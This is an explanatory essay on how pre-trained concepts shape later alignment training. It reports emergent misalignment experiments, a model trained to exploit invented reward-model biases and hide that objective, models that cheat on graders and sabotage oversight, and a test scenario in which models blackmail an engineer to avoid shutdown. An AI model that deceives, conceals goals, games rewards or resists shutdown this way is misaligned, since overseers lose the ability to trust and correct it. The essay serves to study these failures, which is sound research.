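A language model learns its concepts from text written by people, which also contains many of the reasons they give for caring about things. Developers train it to behave in particular ways only afterwards. It therefore probably has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone tries to make it honest or helpful, whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness. Some researchers think this removes the main obstacle that kept natural selection from making fitness our ancestors' goal.

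### Predicting text, then shaping behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the base objective is to predict text. The network reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training reduces the average loss.

Training a language model to predict the next word favours any internal variable that improves its predictions. Suppose a detective in a novel asks a character where the stolen ring is, and the ring is in her pocket. A network that represents her as a liar can predict a denial. If this raises the probability it gives to the correct next word from 0.2 to 0.6, its loss on that word falls from about 1.6 to 0.5. Over many such passages, gradient descent is likely to build something like a concept of honesty, even though nobody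 has rewarded the network for being honest.

The developers then fine-tune the model by adjusting the same parameters further with a different objective. They may train it to imitate examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Fine-tuning can take very little data. In some of the experiments below, 6,000 examples on one subject changed a model's behaviour on many others.

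### Carlsmith's comparison with evolution

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the argument in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives that will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough. Carlsmith replies that a model has to understand words like "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early, because it starts by learning from a vast amount of human writing. Training may therefore be able to point a model's motives at honesty, even though selection couldn't point human motives at genetic fitness. He accepts that a model could understand honesty and not care about it, and claims only that having the concept so early makes it more likely to structure the model's motives.

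Carlsmith offers some evidence from existing models. Researchers who look inside them often find representations that people recognise, although they may be missing others that people wouldn't recognise. Fairly basic fine-tuning has produced good behaviour that carries over, imperfectly, to new situations. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, it has mostly been for reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task. He also complains that pessimists count each episode of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

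Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, is far from certain. He thinks it quite plausible that models' motives would look very strange if we understood them, and that the same will be true of more powerful systems. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares partly because he thinks a system that safely follows instructions could have somewhat strange motives without causing a disaster.

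Our ancestors had the concept of grandchildren, but selection still didn't make grandchildren their overriding goal. That result may not carry over to language models. If Turner is right, a genome can't address a concept that an animal has yet to learn. Gradient descent works on the trained network itself, so it can strengthen the connection between an existing concept of honesty and the choice of an answer, even if nobody knows where in the network the concept is.

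### A window for noisy data

Wentworth gave an earlier version of the argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He points out that a simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees but, like AIXI's programs, would not make them easy to find. Yet in many real networks that learn only to predict, a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever information about one part of the world matters to things far away. The positions of the molecules in a trunk make no difference on the other side of the forest, so a network with limited capacity predicts better if it ignores them.

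Wentworth expects that humans have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems that learn by prediction, including neural networks, will develop a simple representation of human values.

Developers would then have to get a model to act on this representation. Any data they collect about what people want is only a proxy, because it records what particular raters said. Wentworth hopes the data will be too noisy to reveal the difference between what people want and what the raters said. A model that already represents human values could then predict the ratings well by using that representation as what he calls "a proxy for our proxy", and would never learn the raters' particular habits.

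Suppose, for illustration, that in 1% of comparisons the raters tend to prefer a longer answer to a more helpful one. Suppose also that "what the raters prefer" takes 20 more bits to specify than "what is helpful", because the model already has a concept of helpfulness. If each rating reflects the raters' usual tendency 80% of the time, each comparison in which the two goals favour different answers gives an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for "what the raters prefer". It takes about 17 of these to make up the 20 bits, or about 1,700 comparisons in total. If the ratings reflect the tendency only 60% of the time, it takes about 17,000. These figures assume an ideal statistical learner, which gradient descent may not resemble. Ratings that are too noisy also won't distinguish helpfulness from unrelated goals.

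Critics doubt that helpfulness has such a head start. People write a lot about how companies train AI systems, so a model that predicts this writing well will probably also have concepts of reward and of raters' approval.

Wentworth himself says there may be no workable level of noise between too much and too little. He gives only a 10–20% chance that training will make a model pursue human values, even if the model has a simple representation of them. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thinks the most likely failure is that developers will try various objectives and keep the systems that seem to work, which selects for systems that look right. They would have no reliable way to tell whether they had succeeded.

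### Whether the order prevents deception

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists conditions for deceptive alignment much like those of Hubinger and colleagues: goal-directed behaviour, long-term goals, a concept of the base objective, and awareness of being in training. He argues that the likelihood of deception depends greatly on the order in which these develop.

Suppose developers want a model to follow instructions within ethical limits, and pre-training has given it a rough concept of those limits. If its motives form around this concept, it can't pretend to share the developers' goal, because it doesn't distinguish that goal from its own. When the concept leads to a bad answer, gradient descent can reduce the loss immediately by improving it, whereas building a second, better concept alongside it would be a much larger change. But if the model's first goal had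 been to make paperclips, the same rough concept would be enough for it to pretend to share the developers' goal, and each improvement to the concept would make it better at pretending.

One objection is that the base objective is not quite what the developers want. If raters consistently reward comforting falsehoods, each improvement to the concept brings it closer to "what gets high ratings". It's also unclear how good the concept has to be at the start. If it is too rough, it is another proxy, and the model may go on pursuing it after forming a better concept of what its developers meant. Other critics say the argument confuses two uses of a concept. A model may use its concept of ethical limits to predict what people will say, and use something else to choose its own actions.

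### Understanding without caring

The last objection is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's reply. They have long expected capable AIs to understand what people want, and they regard getting the AIs to care about it as a separate problem. They usually compare AIs to people, who kept using contraception after learning why sex evolved. But people learned about fitness after their motives had formed, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the concept comes first.

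In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asks whether researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should have become more optimistic after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argues that they expected it to be hard to obtain a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would, and that asking GPT-4 comes close to providing one. He doesn't claim that they expected AIs to misunderstand human values. One reply is that developers could always have asked a person to rate outcomes, and that the hard part is making an AI's choices depend on the ratings.

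On their book's website, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target. Giving an AI part of our values is different from giving it all of them with a low weight. Suppose an AI divides its resources between people, who get a share h, and something else, and maximises 0.001√h + 0.999√(1 − h). It gives people about a millionth of its resources, which could still be a great deal. But if the first term counts something that merely resembles flourishing people, such as recordings of happy conversations, and the AI can make the recordings without people, then people get nothing.

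Pre-training supplies the intended concept along with similar ones, so a model can have the right concept and still be trained towards the wrong one. People worry most about the concept of rater approval. A helpful answer usually pleases the raters, but so does a confident answer with a mistake they can't detect. A model may have separate concepts of "true" and "convincing to the person reading this", and raters who never catch the mistake reward the second.

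### Insecure code and bad advice

Experiments on narrow fine-tuning give the best evidence of how training selects among concepts a model already has. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

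Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then gave every copy 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

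Training on wrong answers produced misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

To test whether the model had simply absorbed a bad character from the thousands of answers it imitated, Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training signal for each answer was a single number from a grader, which gave incorrect answers higher scores. Broad misalignment appeared again, and it was stronger in a version of the model that hadn't had safety training. The researchers conclude that misalignment of this kind is "easy to specify", perhaps because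 the model already represents it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

Other researchers reproduced the effect in much smaller models, some with half a billion parameters. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers remained coherent. The experiments also included fine-tuning that could change only one of the model's many weight matrices, and only in a very restricted way. Such a small change seems unlikely to create a concept of villainy from nothing.

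### Persona features

Wang and colleagues then looked for the concept inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set. They trained it on the activity that pre-training text produced in a middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them about 2.1 million directions, or latents. They compared how active each latent was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and picked 1,000 of the latents whose activity had increased most.

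To find out which latents affected behaviour, they added each one to the model's activity. At every token, they replaced the activity h in that layer with h + αd, where d is the latent's direction, and chose the strength α so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. For ten latents, adding the latent made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

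The strongest of these latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on speech by morally dubious characters in the pre-training text, and on prompts that try to get round a model's restrictions by asking it to play a character. The increase in its activity distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other latents are associated with sarcasm, including passages of deliberately bad advice. These latents already had meanings in text that no one wrote to train an assistant.

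If this is right, pre-training supplies a stock of characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the malicious ones because they are more likely to give such advice, which lowers the loss. Malicious characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model's answers become worse on every subject. The evidence supports Carlsmith's claim that early concepts can structure later behaviour. It also shows how a model can learn a neighbouring concept in place of the one it was shown. The model learns "be a villain" even though "give bad advice about cars and behave normally otherwise" fits the training data equally well and is much closer to what the examples show.

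In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrower solution by changing the schedule for training a model on one of these datasets. They found no strong runs that both kept the training loss as low and gave better answers elsewhere. They also found that the model's internal activity on the test prompts before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends partly on associations the model already had.

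Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthen the case with a replication in four other models whose parameters are public, reported in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single latent made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text associated with the influential latents, they repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts.

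Wang and colleagues looked mainly at latents that became more active. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines those that became less active, and finds that many are associated with explaining things and giving sensible advice. The latent whose activity fell most also responds most strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no loss of coherence. However, suppressing such latents in the original model often did little to make it malicious. Training on bad advice therefore seems to weaken the model's usual assistant character as well as strengthen a malicious one.

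### How deep the change goes

None of these experiments shows a model planning towards harm. The models answered separate questions, and adding the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o sound like a comically evil character. A model could play that character without having harmful goals. The sparse autoencoder can show that a direction affects what the model writes, but not whether the model uses that direction to choose between plans, as it would if it had a malicious mesa-objective.

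The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model they had trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. After 180 steps, however, some kinds of bad behaviour in a wider set of tests hadn't returned to their original levels, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the villain persona more than it changed the habit of writing insecure code.

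This is mildly reassuring about malicious personas, but it suggests that good ones may be shallow too. GPT-4o had been through OpenAI's full training, yet further training on a few thousand bad answers was enough to weaken its assistant persona. If training can easily connect a concept to behaviour, more training may break that connection just as easily.

The toxic persona latent can at least serve as an early warning. In mixtures of good and bad examples, misalignment appeared when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent became more active when only 5% was bad and the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what behaviour they were looking for and compared the model before and after a short period of training. An unknown motive that had formed gradually would be harder to find.

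In the same work, the researchers trained models to cheat on real programming problems by exploiting how answers were scored. A capable programming model surely has the concept of a program that works, but this training rewarded a good score instead. The models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, yet they became more likely to deceive people, make things up and sabotage attempts to oversee them. The toxic persona latent was also more active. The researchers rewarded cheating deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would have this effect, but it does show that training can make a model pursue a good score on a test even when it has the concept of what the test is meant to measure.

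### Concepts that people haven't settled

The concepts-first argument works best for targets that people write about often and mostly agree on. One rough test is whether people can pick up the concept from a few examples, without a definition. Most people can do this for trees and probably for kindness, but they tend to get evolutionary fitness wrong until someone defines it. Critics add that the boundaries of some concepts depend on who is judging. Whether a way of influencing someone counts as harmful, for example, depends partly on the judge's values, so a model that predicts the world well won't necessarily draw the line where the judge would.

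The meaning of honesty may be unsettled in new cases. Human writing covers lies, half-truths and tactful silences, all by speakers who can only guess what their listeners will conclude. Suppose an AI could predict exactly what a reader would believe after reading each of a thousand true sentences. By choosing a sentence, it would choose the reader's beliefs. Some people might call the AI honest if every sentence was true. Others might require it to choose the sentence that left the reader with the most accurate picture, or the one the reader would have asked for. As with carbon-14, people didn't need to decide between these meanings until the new case arose.

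The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks this would happen often with a superintelligent AI, because it would probably have options that people couldn't have imagined, and our concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. He adds that nobody can give a direct example, since any option a human author could describe would be one a human had thought of.

On moral questions, even familiar cases may be unsettled. Dale and Saad write in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. They also discuss the argument that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. A model can learn from human writing what people approve of and how they argue about it. Developers may instead want it to pursue what people ought to approve of, but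 the writing contains many competing accounts of that and no agreed way to choose between them.

Developers can sometimes teach a model a concept it lacks by writing new documents that explain it. But they have to understand the concept well enough to describe it, and they have to decide at least some of the borderline cases themselves.

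## Teaching a model a new concept and then a motive

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic taught a language model a concept they had made up, then trained the model to act on it. They wanted a model with a secret aim so that other researchers could practise finding it. But their method also tests whether training can attach a motive to a concept the model has only just learned.

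### Invented biases

Human raters are slow, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' judgements, and use its scores to train the language model. Reward models make systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues wrote a list of 52 supposed mistakes, most of them odd. According to the list, for instance, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where chocolate would ruin the dish, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

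The model already had concepts of chocolate, recipes and reward models, but not the idea that reward models have these particular preferences. It was in a better position than a forager that registers only sweetness, because it could build the new concept from ones it already had.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Both teams trained their models in three stages.

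They began with synthetic documents, which a language model writes in the style of ordinary web pages. The documents presented the 52 biases as findings of an Oxford study. The model learned to predict this text, as in pre-training, and was not rewarded at this stage for acting on the biases.

Next, they trained the model to exploit most of the biases, but held out five. Marks and colleagues had it imitate suitable answers and then used reinforcement learning. Sheshadri and colleagues collected six answers to each prompt, and for four of them told the model that its goal was to get the highest possible score from a reward model. They paired the two answers that showed the most biases with the two that showed the fewest. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the answer with more biases in each pair more likely relative to the other. This stage covered 46 biases.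 The one that was neither covered nor held out is presumably the bias against answers that admit to flaws in a model's training, which they used in the last stage.

That stage trained the model to hide its objective. Before it, the model would tell users that its unwanted film recommendations came from errors in reward models. Afterwards it almost never did, even when the user already knew about those errors.

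### Behaviour on the held-out biases

Both models also came to exploit the five held-out biases, which suggests that training attached a motive to the concept rather than to a list of behaviours. Suppose chocolate was one of the five. A model that had learned to do whatever reward models rate highly would put chocolate in an onion soup, because it had learned from the documents that they rate chocolate highly, whereas a model that had learned only 46 separate habits would have no reason to add it.

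When Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama to imitate the high-scoring answers instead of using DPO, it exploited the training biases more but the held-out biases less. They had tried to remove every example in which a held-out bias could have applied, but they suspect that some got through. If one of these was a recipe without chocolate, imitating it would teach the model to leave chocolate out. DPO learns only from the difference between two answers, so it would teach the model nothing about chocolate if neither recipe contained any.

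Sheshadri and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to examine Llama's activations. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the documents describing the biases. This suggests that the behaviour and the documents share a representation, although the feature is also active for chemistry and other technical subjects.

### Whether the documents were enough

The documents alone must have produced some of the behaviour, because imitation training lowered Llama's use of the held-out biases from the level it had reached after the documents. But the second stage also contributed when it used DPO, which raised Llama's use of those biases well above that level without showing the model examples of them.

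Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, separated the two stages more cleanly. They wrote documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. The researchers trained two models on the documents and then on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the traits. The models never showed the other trait after either stage alone. After both stages, they showed it in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and the character.

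Other kinds of fine-tuning had much less effect. Another character, Quanquer, is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Of the models that had read about Quanquer, one fine-tuned to be interested in chemistry expressed a wish to conquer humanity in 10% of answers, and one fine-tuned to be interested in artificial intelligence never did.

These results count against the idea that documents are enough, but they also suggest another explanation for the held-out biases. No single aim would make someone both talk like a rubber duck and discourage friendships. The models seem to have learned that the two traits go together, so training on one brought out the other. This can happen even when two traits are linked only through a third. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led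 to whisky recommendations 64% of the time, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. Marks and colleagues' documents described 52 biases as a group, so training on most of them might have brought out the rest in the same way.

A better test uses a bias that the documents never mentioned. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models a set of news articles, one of which reported, for example, that reward models prefer bullet points. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer used bullet points. For comparison, they attributed the same preference to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Training widened the gap between the two cases by 11 percentage points in the original model. In Llama the gap grew only slightly, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. The original model therefore seems to have learned something about pleasing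 reward models in general, though the effect was modest.

Even then, a model might follow a reward model's preference because it expects users to share it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns its grader likes a certain way of writing Python loops and starts writing them that way. To tell whether the model wants to please the grader or the user, researchers have to give it reason to believe that the two want different things.

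### What the auditors found

Four teams that didn't know the hidden objective then investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. Marks and colleagues report that these three found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

Some unusual prompts did overcome the model's training in concealment. When researchers had it write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, it revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts. When they had it complete a passage about an assistant with strange habits, it did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on Llama after Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it to hide its objective.

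The auditors with full access had an advantage because the documents describing the concept were in the training data. Without such documents, investigators may have more trouble. Anthropic's *AuditBench* contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour for AI agents to investigate. The agents sometimes gathered useful evidence but failed to reach the right hypothesis.

### Text about how AIs behave

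Developers can use the same order of training to teach a model values they want it to have. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has read about AIs. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on 4,174 situations in which an AI has to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

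For 2,671 of these situations, the researchers had other language models write thousands of documents about AIs that behave well in similar circumstances and explain why. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and reduced the rate of bad choices in those situations from 45% to 9%. The other 1,503 situations are more informative because none of the documents were based on them, and there the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI instead lowered the two rates only to 31% and 22%.

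Much of the difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents still helped when they appeared only in the last 1% of pre-training. They lowered average scores on general tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

The models were small and chose between two written options, and the researchers didn't use reinforcement learning. They found that the documents didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment.

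OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports much weaker effects in a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, without any safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the smaller models. On tests where the model acted by using tools, their average scores did not differ significantly.

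In ordinary conversation, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did about as well on most tests as the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after fine-tuning, their model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make the subject of alignment more salient. If so, the documents mainly supply or strengthen a concept, and later training determines what the model does with it.

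### Documents about a developer's values

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses documents to teach them those values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this approach on a scenario in which a model is about to be shut down and learns that the employee responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmail him by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then on a small set of general conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

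If a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, training it on some of the traits may bring out the others. Kutasov and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues' result as one reason to expect this.

They also compared training on good actions with training on the reasons for them. They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a person facing a dilemma worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The diamond maximiser had a definition of its goal but no reasons for it, and these results suggest that reasons can help a model handle cases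 its trainers didn't show it.

Anthropic ran these tests on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim the method would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also found that a model could answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. It had learned what Claude was supposed to value without fully adopting those values.

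### Training that contradicts the documents

Fine-tuning data usually contain mistakes, so it matters how easily a few bad examples can override the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter that gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

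The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI broke the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. The researchers call this surprising, but an ideal statistical learner would probably have switched too, because the other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well and the 164 all favoured the lower price. The documents seem to have determined the model's motive only when the later training examples fitted both motives.

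Baines and colleagues also ran a version of the held-out test. Fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, while the other two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. With an invented dialect called Python 4, however, compliance with the held-out rules fell during fine-tuning.

The training method mattered here as well. In one model, the documents raised compliance with the charter by 34 percentage points when the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When they allowed written reasoning, the model often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it, before picking the cheapest crew anyway.

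Other researchers have used documents to try to limit what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary. The token had no associations until the model read documents describing it as the sign of a special setting in which AIs may behave badly. The researchers then trained the model to give risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model without this preparation. Putting the same words in the instructions made no difference to a model that hadn't read the documents, so the effect came from the concept the documents taught.

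The method didn't work reliably in either a smaller or a larger model of the same family, and instructions similar to those used in training brought back some of the bad behaviour. Simply describing the bad behaviour in the instructions during training worked at least as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that a related method, which used about 56,000 documents presenting cheating on training tasks as compatible with good values, did not prevent emergent misalignment in a model that then learned to cheat.

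### What designers need to know

Designers can teach a concept this way only if they have it themselves. Marks and colleagues invented the biases, so they had a complete list of them. The god in Barnett's proposal to use culture could likewise write lessons about genetic fitness. But designers who want an AI to be honest can't write documents that settle whether it may steer people's beliefs by choosing which true things to say if they haven't decided that themselves.

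The designers must also be able to describe the concept in a form the model can learn from. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material presented as conversation. Description without examples may not be enough. When Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations of the two held-out rules in their documents with the same amount of general description, the documents had less effect. This is a serious limitation if the designers want a model to behave well in situations they can't yet imagine, since they can't demonstrate good behaviour in them.

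Finally, the designers need to test what the model has learned. Asking it questions can show whether it has the concept. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on open questions about values and on the blackmail test, so questions that test recall can sometimes indicate more than memory. But in the trading voyages experiment, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% knew its rules about equally well, and both claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit. The researchers could tell them apart only by giving them cases in which the charter and the lowest price led to different choices. They knew which cases to build because they had chosen the rival motive themselves.

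## Finding a concept in a trained planner and redirecting it

Developers who use documents to teach a model a concept have to describe that concept. They might avoid this by letting the system form its own world-model, looking for the concept there, and connecting the planning process to what they find. They would then only have to recognise the concept.

### Retargeting the search

John Wentworth describes a simple version of this, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He assumes that the system's world-model contains something like the concepts people use, and that the system plans with a general search process, which takes a goal as an input and looks for ways to achieve it. Developers would find the search process and the concept that matches their target, then make that concept the search's goal, replacing whatever mesa-objective training had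 produced. For example, if a forager could tell which food was nourishing but still searched for sweet food, they would disconnect sweetness from the search and connect nourishment instead.

Wentworth cautions that the system may have no single concept that matches the target, in which case developers would have to express the target in terms of the concepts the system does have. He guesses that this would be easier for "user intention" than for "human values". Developers would also have to choose the right target. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

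Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that developers would need to understand only the system's world-model, not its goals or rules of thumb. He expects the world-model to be a separate module whose parts share a consistent format, so working out the format might let developers interpret the whole module at once. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) provides some evidence of a simple format. In two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong, linear formulas recovered the positions of objects from the networks' activity, and shifting the activity along the formulas' directions changed the networks' predictions. But engineers had built these networks as world-models, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary system would develop a separate one.

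The concept may also be too vague to use. According to *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a system may have only very fuzzy concepts of what we care about. One critic of Ruthenis adds that a system may have several rough versions of a human concept, and that its training affects which ones it has. Developers would then have to influence how the world-model forms as well as learn to read it.

### When chess concepts become readable

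DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A hand-coded tree search uses these numbers to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied when human chess concepts appear in the network during training.

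The researchers treated a concept as a function that assigns a number to each chess position. The number might be 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or it might be a king safety score from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the concept's value from the network's activations. The probe computes w·z + b, where z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer, and a penalty during fitting keeps most of the weights in w at zero. They fitted probes to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions, repeating this for each of the network's 20 layers at many points in the network's training. For concepts with a continuous range of values, they measured the probe's accuracy with r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing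 the average.

Training lasted a million steps, and many concepts started becoming more readable around step 32,000. For Stockfish's overall score, r² began to rise substantially after step 16,000, was above 0.75 in the middle layers by step 64,000, and levelled off at about step 128,000. A second training run gave very similar results.

A concept that can be read from a network may have no effect on its play, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's own estimate of the result from a handful of concepts. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, began to matter at about training step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility from about step 32,000. The researchers also gave the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had not yet seen these figures, sample games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step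 32,000 understood material much better than the one from step 16,000, and that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety.

Developers who wanted to make king safety AlphaZero's goal would therefore have had to wait until about 3% of the way through its training, when the network already valued material. They would also have had to look in the right layer, since threats, for example, were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder in later ones, perhaps because the network used them in intermediate calculations and then discarded them. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to read in any layer.

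McGrath and colleagues stress that a probe measures only correlation. It may detect something that usually accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, and they didn't edit the network to check. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, tested separately whether the network encoded a concept and whether the program used it to win. The program became able to use the "bridge", a pattern that connects two pieces, about 60% of the way through training, but the network encoded some information about it earlier. The program never fully used concepts that describe useless moves. In 25% of the tests at the end of training, it still played moves that couldn't affect the game.

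Probes can find only concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that don't appear in human games and turned them into puzzles to test whether four leading grandmasters could learn them.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, went further by editing a network's activity to change where the network went. It had learned to reach cheese in mazes where the cheese was always within the five-by-five area of squares in the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

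The researchers examined 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. A formula based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the split, predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy. The network therefore seems to have at least two goals, and it is more likely to pursue the cheese when the cheese is close.

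The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 affected behaviour, they replaced their activity with activity from a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

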